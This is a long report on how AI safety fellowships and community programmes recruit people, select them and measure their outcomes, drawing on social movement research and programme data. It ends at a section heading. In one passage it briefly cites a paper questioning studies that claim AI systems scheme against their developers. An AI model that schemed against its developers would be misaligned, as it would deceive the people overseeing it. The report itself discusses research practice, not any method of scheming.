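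MATS (2026) added a founding and field-building track to its autumn cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December. It is too early to know whether the track has led to jobs or new organisations. In London, early-career generalists who had met the same gap set up Gen Stream, which looks for competence and judgment more than credentials. It warns that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

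MATS has also created a residency for up to 30 experienced people a year, lasting six to 24 months and paying $155,000 to $285,000. *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* presents the Bridge track as a way into AI safety for experienced professionals, but MATS (2026) says in its call for applications that the track is not for people new to research. The Incubation track requires at least one founder with research experience or evidence of research ability. The residency could help a professor of machine learning or a senior industry researcher move into AI safety, but it would do little for Clay's Applicant B or most of the 18 professionals in the interviews. MATS planned to make its first offers in late December 2026.

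These programmes are small. The Generator Residency trains generalists, and at the size of its first cohort it would take about nine years to train as many people as MATS did in two cohorts of 120. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years and plans to expand the residency, along with a new incubator for non-technical projects. Public campaigning groups also let people without research skills contribute, usually as volunteers.

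### People who want the credential

Other critics think that fellowships have become too open to people who care little about the risk. Habryka told Kidd that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker, and he believes that growth is part of the cause. As a field gains money and prestige, more people want a share of it and learn to look like suitable candidates. References, applications and test scores then reveal less about who is really committed. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards every year and had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them. Habryka did not find a falling acceptance rate reassuring, because the rate would also fall if more people were chasing the credential.

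Simon Lermen, who had been a fellow in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, partly agreed. In both cohorts, few fellows were fully convinced that very powerful AI was coming and threatened human survival, and some in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about the risk. But he believed that most fellows were very concerned about it. In a poll of the eighth cohort, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. Lermen guessed that the quality of fellows had gone down slightly, though the fourth cohort had included more very incompetent people.

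Lermen suggested that MATS should say plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, to put off people who only want something for their CV. Applicants could also answer basic questions about the risk, such as why a trained system might seek power, without using the internet or a chatbot.

A commenter who disagreed thought applicants could easily prepare for such questions. The commenter also argued that people can build useful tools for safety research without sharing the fear, and that mentors are the best judges of whom they need. Another replied that a fellowship cannot control what people do afterwards, so it should choose those whose motives will keep them working on the problem. In this second commenter's view, it would be bad if fellows did good work at MATS and then went to OpenAI to make models more capable.

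Prestige is only one possible explanation. Some people had been interested in AI safety for years before MATS existed. Many of them probably joined the early cohorts, so the later, larger cohorts had to draw on people who had discovered the subject more recently. MATS has also moved from theoretical research towards experiments, and mentors look for different skills in experimental work.

MATS's own data cannot show whether commitment has declined. Mentors rate it, but the four ratings they give each fellow mostly reflect one overall impression. The formula MATS used to narrow the applicant pool for summer 2026 has no separate score for commitment, although applicants describe their motivation on the form. This also matters for Clay's argument, because if employers treat a MATS fellowship as proof of commitment while MATS selects mainly for research ability, they may overlook committed outsiders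 and hire insiders who are less committed than they appear.

The community route has the same problem. A commenter who had helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020 recalled their clearest success in changing someone's career. The participant arrived with little interest in AI safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later they took a job at OpenAI making its models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

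### Men and women

Selection could also favour one sex. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares the numbers of men and women whom mentors judged good enough to take, whether or not they got an offer. For the seventh and eighth cohorts, MATS had to use an approximate measure. The table covers only applicants who gave their gender, and in summer 2026 more than a third did not.

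| Cohort | Women's share of applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Ninth | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate in two cohorts and men in the other two. Over all four, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage for either sex. MATS also looked at race, but the groups were small and many applicants to the ninth cohort did not answer the question about race.

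Equal pass rates among applicants don't show whether suitable people were missing from the pool. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally suited to a fellowship, but only 700 of the men and 300 of the women apply. If 8% of each group pass, the programme gets 56 men and 24 women and can truthfully report equal pass rates. Those rates could also be equal when selection is unfair. If only women with unusually strong records apply, they should pass more often than men, so an equal rate would suggest that they faced a higher standard.

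The rising share of women among applicants is encouraging, though MATS cannot tell whether it helped cause the rise. If women in AI safety are less likely than men to reapply after a rejection, as Brands and Fernandez-Mateo found among executives, this would lower the number of female applicants but would not show in their success rate.

### A small circle

A field that hires people it already knows may also hear less criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community of researchers, funders and AI company staff who often live, work and socialise together in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, said that taking on someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This is a sensible way to save time, but it keeps newcomers out for reasons unrelated to their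 ability.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed work on alignment as "very fringe". In 2023 he had listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing through the usual academic channels: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that studied language models first, complained that newcomers working on interpretability ignored its conferences and reinvented its methods.

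Transformer also cites a 2025 paper on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. The paper warned that most of the studies claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who expected very powerful AI soon and might read too much into their results. It compared them to researchers 50 years earlier who had persuaded themselves that apes were learning language.

Safety researchers have good reasons to avoid academic publishing. Hobbhahn pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers leave it to chatbots. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives good evidence that outsiders distrust the field, but much less evidence that insularity has led its researchers to wrong conclusions. Relations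 with universities are improving, and one interpretability researcher told Transformer that safety had become extremely popular there.

The remedies for credential-seeking conflict with the remedies for insularity. A test like Lermen's would favour applicants who already know the standard arguments about catastrophe, and many of them learned those arguments from the same forums and courses. It would put off some careerists, but it could also exclude the sceptical academics who are best placed to find mistakes in the field's work.

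## How community-based recruitment works

Fellowships tend to miss outsiders, but community-based recruitment into AI safety asks very little of them at first. A newcomer hears about the risks, tries something small, keeps meeting the same people, takes on some responsibility and, in some cases, moves into paid work. The losses are hard to count because people can leave at any point without anyone rejecting them. Political movements recruit in much the same way, and sociologists have studied for decades at which stages they lose people.

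### First contact

People may stay away from a student group for reasons other than lack of interest. Klandermans and Oegema's 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement gave four reasons why people had stayed away from a mass demonstration: they did not sympathise with the movement, nobody had tried to recruit them, they were not motivated enough, or something prevented them from going. Each reason needs a different remedy. A more persuasive talk won't reach a student whose university has no group, and even a new group won't help a nurse who works in the evenings.

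A newcomer's first contact with AI safety usually takes an hour or two. Donors pay for many of the podcasts and videos, and student volunteers run campus talks. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, supports people who explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 Transformer article about ordinary people outside the field. News also attracts some people without any spending on outreach. Kairos reports that many recent applicants to its programmes trace their interest to events such as the appearance of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

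Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety student group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds. Even among the top 30, the universities without a group have about 200,000 students in total. A group usually starts because one unusually determined student founds it, with little guidance at first. At universities without a group, students who care about the subject may never be invited to anything, so the Initiative looks for potential founders and tries to persuade them to start one.

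### A first task

Most people start with an introductory course, which they can drop at any time. BlueDot has reached 7,000 people with a team that 80,000 Hours puts at seven, because facilitators lead the discussions and everyone follows the same curriculum.

Finishing a course is fairly weak evidence of what someone will do next. Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed 1,856 people about their part in the Danish movement supporting refugees. People who took part in low-risk activities were much more likely to take part in high-risk ones too, but different factors influenced the two. Emotional reactions and being free to take part were among the most important influences on low-risk activity. The survey recruited through Facebook, so it probably reached the more active supporters. If the pattern holds for AI safety, a rush of sign-ups after alarming news may not lead to a similar rise in career changes.

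### Meeting the same people again

The best-known study of who follows through concerns Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, most of them students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project was beginning. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the application forms of 720 people who went and 241 applicants, about a quarter of the total, who didn't go.

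Both groups had cared enough to apply, but the people who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. McAdam concluded that strong beliefs make people willing to take part, while experience and friends get them to act on those beliefs. His argument covers activism that involves sacrifice as well as danger, so it applies reasonably well to leaving a secure job for an uncertain one.

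The forms were a good source, because applicants filled them in before anyone knew who would go. But friends may not have caused the difference, since someone with several friends on the project might also have had a freer summer or more sympathetic parents. The study also cannot show whether friendship draws in people who had never thought of joining, because everyone in it had applied.

McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, himself criticized how researchers had used such findings. Most studies questioned activists after they had joined and found that they knew other activists, but many people who don't take part know activists too. He and Ronnelle Paulsen had proposed that recruitment depends on four things. Someone has to ask the person to take part. The person has to see the movement as fitting an identity that matters to them. The people who support that identity have to approve,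 and nobody else important to the person can strongly object. Recruitment is much more likely to succeed if one close friend takes the person through the whole sequence.

An engineering student might go to a reading group because her friend asked her, and stay because she finds careful engineers there. A 45-year-old manager could find the arguments just as convincing and still not move into the field, because his family depends on his salary, and better course materials would not change that.

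An online course that ends after a few weeks provides information but few lasting ties. People probably form more of these ties at ML4Good's residential camps, where participants live and study together, and in student groups that meet every week. Volunteers do most of the work in student groups. Kairos supports them through Pathfinder, which it says had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025. By summer 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 in its early days.

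Kairos pays for a group's expenses, such as computing, speakers and pizza, and graduate students can apply for a stipend. It also gives each organiser a mentor. Kairos asks mentors in its *Pathfinder Fellowship* for three one-hour calls, one a week, then further calls every month or two, and a half-hour check-in with Kairos about once a month. This probably takes less than ten hours a semester. The mentors have run a student group themselves, typically for at least a year, so Pathfinder uses hardly any of the senior researchers' time that limits MATS.

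SPAR needs more from its mentors. In autumn 2025 it had 309 mentees on 80 projects, about four per project. According to SPAR, projects last three months and typically take mentees 5–20 hours a week, or 65–260 hours in total. Mentors choose to give 2–10 hours a week. If each project has one mentor, each mentee's share is between half an hour and two and a half hours a week. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, a much larger group than the senior researchers whom MATS's advisers rate highly. Until early 2026, Kairos ran both SPAR and Pathfinder with a staff of three.

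80,000 Hours warns that student groups easily fall apart without strong organisers. Students graduate, so a group has to replace its leaders every few years or close.

### Taking on responsibility

Some groups are much better than others at turning members into leaders. Hahrie Han, a political scientist, examined why in her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*. She spent two years observing 12 local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She told Good Authority that she chose the chapters in pairs. Both chapters in a pair worked on the same issue, in similar communities and with similar recruits, but one was much better at getting people involved.

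Han distinguished mobilising from organising. A mobiliser recruits people who are already willing to take a particular action, such as signing a petition. An organiser tries to build people's motivation and skills so that they can do more later, including leading others. The chapters with high engagement did both.

*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, by a member of EA Netherlands, the Dutch effective altruism organisation, reports that all three of the high-engagement environmental chapters held events that mixed politics with socialising, such as dinners and bike rides with an advocacy goal, and that none of the low-engagement ones did. At a phone bank that Han watched, volunteers spent up to half an hour on snacks and conversation before making any calls, and one who had finished early stayed to keep his friends company.

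High-engagement chapters also let volunteers plan events and make decisions about them. In one low-engagement chapter, a staff member tried to make things easy for activists by giving them tasks and exact instructions. Both kinds of chapter had standing committees, where people could drift for months, but two of the high-engagement chapters also set up teams with a defined goal and an end date. According to Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of the book, leaders in high-engagement chapters helped volunteers reflect on what had worked and gave emotional as well as technical support.

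Twelve chapters is a small sample, and cause and effect could run the other way. Low-engagement chapters held fewer social events partly because too few people would have come. Han tested part of her explanation in field experiments, which she later reported in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016). Organisations that behaved more like friends, by responding to people's goals and referring to a shared past and future, got more people to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. The experiments give better evidence of cause than the comparison of chapters, but they measured fairly small commitments and do not show that the same approach produces leaders.

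AI Safety Camp comes closest to Han's advice on giving people responsibility. It runs online and part-time, and anyone can apply to lead a project. In early 2024, when the camp was short of money, one of its organisers described accepting any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could reduce AI risk, and no great danger of doing harm. The organiser discussed that account with every prospective leader. Leaders suggest a project, write a plan with the organisers' help and work on it alongside their team, and the organiser considered this much easier than general mentoring. Leaders do not have to be mentors, so the camp can add projects without competing for well-known researchers.

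The organiser argued that MATS takes the best mentors and fellows but leaves dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. Some camp participants go on to MATS, which the organiser took as proof that the camp helps people whom MATS does not yet recognise. This is some evidence, but MATS might have taken a few of them anyway. Critics doubted the camp's quality control, and one commenter thought there was at least a 30% chance that funders had turned it down for a good reason. The organiser conceded that, with more staff, the camp could help leaders improve their projects.

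Group leaders often leave for other work. 80,000 Hours reports that most Pathfinder fellows have gone on to pursue research jobs, although their experience suits them to fieldbuilding. These moves add researchers to the field but leave the groups with fewer of the people best able to train the next organisers.

### The hand-over to paid work

Volunteering on a project can earn someone a recommendation that employers trust, but the person who saw the good work often does not know who is hiring. Kairos thinks this poor communication has become a major bottleneck, and is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database through which programmes can pass on information about participants who consent.

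Kairos also runs short in-person workshops, and planned six between June and November 2026 with about 30 people at each. It considers them the best way it knows to move people who already understand AI safety into full-time work. McAdam's findings give some reason to believe this, since a few days together create ties that a mailing list cannot. But Kairos is judging its own workshops and has given no figures to support the claim, and attendees may already have been close to changing jobs.

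The workshops had about 180 places in all, while SPAR alone drew 6,000 applications for one round during the year. Most people who start on the open route will not get a job through it. Many never wanted one, and some will find that the work does not suit them.

The strongest participants now move into AI safety work faster. When Kairos started in 2024, it expected them to take one to three years to have an impact, and it now estimates five to nine months. This estimate covers only those it regards as among the most promising, such as the top tenth in SPAR. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some students to drop out of university and some professionals to leave well-paid jobs to train.

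Getting hired does not always make someone feel part of the community. In comments on Transformer, one reader described outsiders who take courses, volunteer, write and finally get a job, then meet a culture hostile to newcomers. Another said that people who do not share the belief in coming catastrophe "feel crazy or ostracized". These complaints are anonymous, but they fit McAdam's account, in which people need support from those around them to keep seeing themselves as part of a movement.

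### When an open programme fills up

Part-time remote programmes can grow quickly. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, about 80 that autumn and more than 130 the following spring. Demand has grown even faster. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

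Those rates are higher than MATS's 5.7%, but many of the successful applicants had applied to several mentors. If we take the midpoint of each range and treat every application as a separate chance, each application had about a 9% chance of success for people who sent one or two, and about a 5% chance for everyone else. Competition also varied widely between projects, from 249 applications for the most popular to five for the least popular. If each had four places, the most popular accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants, while the least popular could accept up to 80%.

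SPAR received 2,400 applications for spring 2026 and 6,000 for the next round, for which Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. These figures probably count people rather than project applications, because the autumn 2025 rates imply that SPAR already received at least 2,400 project applications that season, when it was smaller. If so, roughly one applicant in eleven would get a place in the latest round. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications were weaker, but the number of very good ones also rose. It has had to automate much of its screening.

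People now disagree about whether SPAR still serves beginners. A commenter on Kane's argument about low acceptance rates said SPAR should concentrate on newcomers and prepare them for more advanced fellowships. The commenter had seen it accept people with several AI safety publications, and others who had already done SPAR more than once, which left fewer places for those who most needed a mentor.

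SPAR does not require research experience, and says that many successful mentees had none. It also tells applicants that research experience always helps, and suggests that technical applicants finish a training curriculum and do some independent research first. Both statements are probably true, because SPAR's mentors choose their own mentees and take part partly to get help with their research. A mentor with four places and 50 applicants has good reason to pick the four who have done similar work before. If most mentors do that, beginners lose out even though no one decided to exclude them, and their chances get worse as demand grows.

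SPAR is also becoming more like a fellowship in other ways. Kairos used to keep costs per participant as low as possible. It now plans to spend more on things like computing and to hire research managers, who will support newer mentors in particular. That should improve the projects, but it will make each extra place more expensive.

### The case for a broad base

Recruits can help without becoming researchers or even employees. Transformer argues that AI safety needs many ordinary supporters, because politicians respond to voters, and companies depend on customers, workers and investors. When the article was published, the field had few such supporters. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

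Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with other groups of voters. Many Americans already dislike AI and worry about jobs, surveillance and their children. According to Transformer, these concerns could lead them to care about the larger risks.

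Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction risk from its agenda. Popular demands, such as a halt to building data centres, do not always make good policy. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups that organise will shape the result.

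Both sides can cite the same poll, in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer concludes that extinction risk may get attention only as part of a coalition. But a coalition whose members rank extinction last might well bargain the issue away, as Leicht fears. No past success settles the matter. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the organisation behind the Frame Fellowship, complained that people in AI safety rarely try anything without firm proof that it works, which nobody can have until someone tries it.

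Transformer's readers raised other problems. One feared that the proposed alliances would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, a serious handicap under a right-wing administration. This reader thought conservatives would respond to the same risks if campaigners described them in conservative terms. Another thought the article confused safety with AI governance, which is much broader. This second reader argued that unemployment is a governance problem, and that it makes no sense to put the most affected people first when a threat would kill everyone.

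PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, already has ordinary supporters protesting, handing out leaflets and writing to politicians as local volunteers. Han's research suggests judging such groups less by the size of a protest than by how many protesters come back and help to run the next one. The EA Netherlands member who summarised her book thought effective altruism, by contrast, had put too much effort into developing a committed core and too little into reaching large numbers of people.

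### The case for selective growth

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports that movement's groups and conferences, published an influential argument for caution in 2017. In its "fidelity model", ideas become distorted as they spread. The amount of distortion depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how much detail it allows, whether the setting encourages people to think, and whether the speaker gets enough feedback to correct misunderstandings. A long conversation does well on all four, while a newspaper headline does badly. The Centre concluded that the movement should prefer accurate channels even if they reach fewer people.

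Small losses add up as an argument passes from person to person. If each retelling preserved 90% of it, about 59% would be left after five retellings. At 70%, only about 17% would be left. In AI safety, "some AI systems may become dangerous in ways we can't yet detect" can easily turn into "AI is evil", which gives a new recruit no idea what to work on.

The model supports intensive contact more strongly than it supports ranking applicants. A course with a facilitator and weekly discussion conveys ideas accurately, and it can be open to anyone. People also need different levels of accuracy. Someone choosing research projects has to understand the arguments in detail, but someone writing to a politician to ask for safety testing can do so sensibly with a much less detailed understanding.

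An accurate explanation also may not lead people to the intended conclusion. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explained the danger at length, and Transformer credits it with helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI. Critics of Kairos's expansion similarly worry that some of the people it trains will help AI companies move faster. Suppose there are 900 people making AI more capable and 100 making it safer, and a programme trains 50 more of each. The first group grows by about 6% and the second by 50%. One critic replied that this might still not be a good trade if a company needs a certain amount of safety work before it can release its next product. The organiser of one university group, who works outside Kairos, answered that its programmes screen for people who care about the outcome and produce far more than one safety worker for each person who goes on to make AI more capable.

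A single member can also damage the whole group's reputation. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A public server will always admit some people a selection panel would reject, but selection does not remove the risk either. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, over a podcast clip in which he talked of burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

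Transformer argues that an organised movement makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to widespread attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but one comparison is weak evidence.

The demand on supervisors' time is a stronger objection. At two to ten hours a week for each group of four, 500 SPAR mentees would use roughly 3,000 to 16,000 hours of mentoring in a round. If those mentors would otherwise have guided fellows at MATS, the loss to MATS could be large. The loss is much smaller if, as SPAR's requirements suggest, many of them are former fellows and PhD students who are learning to supervise. In that case, SPAR also trains future mentors, though it still takes up some of the mentoring time available now.

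Open programmes can also raise hopes that the job market cannot meet. One forum commenter who had worked in AI policy said the effective altruism movement did "a terrible job" of explaining how hard it is to get an AI safety job. The commenter wanted programmes to publish blunt figures, such as ten places for 300 applicants, and funders to judge local organisers more by whether members later won internships or published papers than by whether they had read a book and enjoyed a hackathon. Another commenter suggested being slower to recommend the career to people who could not afford months without pay. That caution matters more now that Kairos reports people are leaving degrees and good jobs to train. Campaigning groups avoid most of the problem because their volunteers usually keep their jobs and do not expect the group to hire them.

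## What the outcome data show about each route

Supporters of fellowships and of open courses both cite former participants who now work in AI safety. Neither side can say how many of them would have entered the field anyway, because almost no programme has compared its participants with similar people who did not take part.

### What programmes publish

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an audit of how 17 programmes evaluate themselves. It covers both routes, with programmes ranging from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program to BlueDot, Pathfinder and AI Safety Camp. Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator, was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for published figures, then checked each one against the live page.

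None of the 17 had published a comparison group, followed up the applicants it rejected, or set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats beside their headline figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Several published different figures in different places, which Thomas-Walters attributed to updating rather than dishonesty.

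Thomas-Walters thought every programme already had what it needed for a comparison, because each scores its applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details. This is probably less true of open courses, which try to add discussion groups when demand rises.

By Thomas-Walters's count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least favourable estimate.

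Thomas-Walters concluded that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. Kidd, who now runs MATS, disagreed in the comments. He believed that the camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and said that MATS, the richest of the programmes, tries to share a lot of data. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Another commenter replied that a grantmaker tries to find the best available grant, which is different from measuring a programme's impact. Coefficient Giving's analyses may be good, but outsiders cannot check or learn from them.

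Kidd accepted that a capable independent evaluator would be better than a grantmaker, but he thought one would be hard to staff, because the work requires a detailed understanding of AI safety and grantmakers already struggle to hire people with it. Nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and people in the field disagree about whether some well-known research has helped at all. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure a programme's final effect on the world, but much weaker reasons for not checking whether the applicants it rejected got the same jobs as the people it accepted.

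The audit soon led ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good's comment on the audit, the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good intended to include one for its next cohort.

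### The headline claims

The placement rate, the share of alumni who go on to work in the field, is the figure applicants and donors see most often. MATS has advertised a rate of 80% among alumni who graduated before 2025, without explaining how it was calculated. MATS's 2024 alumni survey gives a similar figure and describes its sample. LASR Labs, a London research programme, makes its placement claim only in recruitment posts. Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, makes its claim in *Support Talos*, an appeal for donations.

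| Programme | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security | Not given |
| MATS | 78% of alumni from the first four cohorts do alignment work | 72 survey replies, a 46% response rate |
| BlueDot | 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, sample or method |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Not given |
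| Talos | 70% of alumni have moved into work that contributes directly to AI safety | 58 of 83 alumni |

In MATS's alumni survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment, but about 85 alumni did not reply. The true figure would be 36% if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field are usually less inclined to answer its surveys, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 78%.

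The figures also depend on what counts as working on AI safety. In the same survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and another 29% were doing independent research. Independent researchers often live on short grants, and one respondent had found this too stressful to continue. In a separate review of fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, 17% had not found employment, and 6% were at technical safety organisations. These percentages all fit a group of 18 people, and the 61% were probably six independent researchers, four PhD students and one employee. All 11 were doing safety work, but someone who saw the 61% in an advertisement might assume they all had jobs.

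Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that the average fellowship kept about as many of its alumni in the field as MATS did. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, which miss alumni who don't list their fellowship, judged by hand who was working in AI safety, and called the results directional. About a fifth of the alumni in the dataset (139) had done more than one fellowship. If each programme counts these people as its own successes, the programmes' combined figures would overstate how many people they have brought into the field.

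BlueDot's 25% figure is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours figures, which imply that about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached hold full-time AI safety jobs. Many of those people may not have finished a course, and a role can be "impactful" without being in AI safety. Either explanation would be acceptable, but BlueDot gives neither.

Unlike most programmes, Talos reports both a numerator and a denominator. But it pays for many of its fellows' six-month placements at think tanks and public bodies, and it does not say whether the 58 include people on placements it was still funding.

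A placement rate also leaves out alumni who end up making AI more capable. One respondent to the MATS survey (1.4%) described their work that way. MATS's longer-term career data show about eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role, so the survey probably missed some alumni who work on capabilities.

### What a placement costs

Talos tells donors that €20,000 pays for one six-month placement, but a lasting career change costs more. Talos planned a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year. That is €50,000 per fellow, or about €71,000 for each one who moves into relevant work if the 70% rate continues. These figures overstate the cost a little, because the budget also covers a new programme for senior professionals. The year before, however, Talos Network had an annual budget of about $2.9 million and expected 35 to 40 new fellows, or roughly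 $73,000 to $83,000 each.

An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 and takes about 20 people, or about €1,500 a place. Such a short course may change far fewer careers per participant than Talos does, but it would still cost less per career changed if it changed the careers of only one in thirty participants. Those changes might be less valuable, though.

Some organisations try to count only the career changes they caused. Future Academy, a career fellowship outside the audit, spent $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow, and estimated that each "counterfactual expected career contribution" cost about $10,000. Those figures imply roughly one contribution per fellow, which would be a very high success rate for any training programme. Future Academy's evaluators warned that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

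Models have the same weakness as surveys if nobody can test their assumptions. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* tried to trace a claim that scientists were assumed to be about ten times as productive as PhD students, but found every ability setting in the published code equal to one. The estimate may still be reasonable, but it comes from the modeller's judgment, not from following any students.

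### Placements that would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger or better only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have filled the post just as well with someone else.

Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people and 80 of them get jobs in AI safety. If 60% of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship accounts for the other 32. If employers would have filled half of those 32 posts equally well without it, the fellowship's net gain is 16 people. At MATS's summer 2026 rates for stipends and computing, 100 fellows cost $2.7 million before staff, housing and extensions, or about $34,000 per placement and $169,000 per person added.

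The result depends heavily on the guesses. If 30% would have arrived anyway and employers would have filled a quarter of the other posts equally well, the gain is 42. If the figures are 80% and three quarters, the gain is 4, though all three programmes would advertise the same 80% placement rate.

MATS's alumni survey gives some hints about who would have entered alignment research anyway. In it, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks these people are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS, and that the programme may be mistaking good selection for good training. But their willingness to work unpaid also shows how much they valued the mentors and colleagues that MATS provided. In an earlier survey, described in Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, 35% said they would have taken part unpaid.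 Some of those who would have accepted little or no money mentioned savings or a job to return to, and others pointed out that MATS already covered housing and food.

Rocket and colleagues also asked the 63 fellows in that cohort what they would have done that winter without MATS. About 24% said they would probably have done alignment research on their own, 13% that they would have done it with a mentor, and 21% that they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. So up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, though most of them with less help. Some of the others might have entered the field later.

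Open programmes face the same doubt. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers can never know which of their later steps it caused. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp made the same point about participants who seemed to have made a leap into research.

Programmes have published almost nothing on whether another candidate would have done the job as well. A reader of the Talos appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos came second among sources of AI policy talent in a 2025 survey of hiring needs by 80,000 Hours, which is some evidence of its value to employers, but employers can rate a source highly just because it makes good hires easier to find. The only partial answer Thomas-Walters found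 was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting cases in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done without the person hired.

The doubt is most serious for junior research jobs, where employers often have several good finalists. It is less serious for posts that employers leave empty, and it hardly applies to founders of organisations, who create the posts themselves.

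A programme can also be useful without adding anyone to the field. One commenter pointed out that employers save time when a fellowship has already tested the candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed, and thought researchers could estimate the saving by asking managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

Kidd defends MATS mainly on speed. He says the programme exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to choose people who would otherwise have stayed out. If the fellowship in the illustration brings the 48 people who would have arrived anyway into the field six months sooner, it adds 24 years of work, or 12 if employers would have filled half of the posts equally well during those months. The 16 extra people add 16 years of work for every year they stay. Using the lower figure, speed would account for about a quarter of the total gain over two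 years but only 7% over ten. If very capable AI is as close as Kidd thinks, placement rates leave out much of what MATS does.

MATS's alumni survey has a little evidence on speed, but it concerns papers and posts, not jobs. About 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, so it is unclear how many alumni chose "probably".

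### Comparing people near the cut-off

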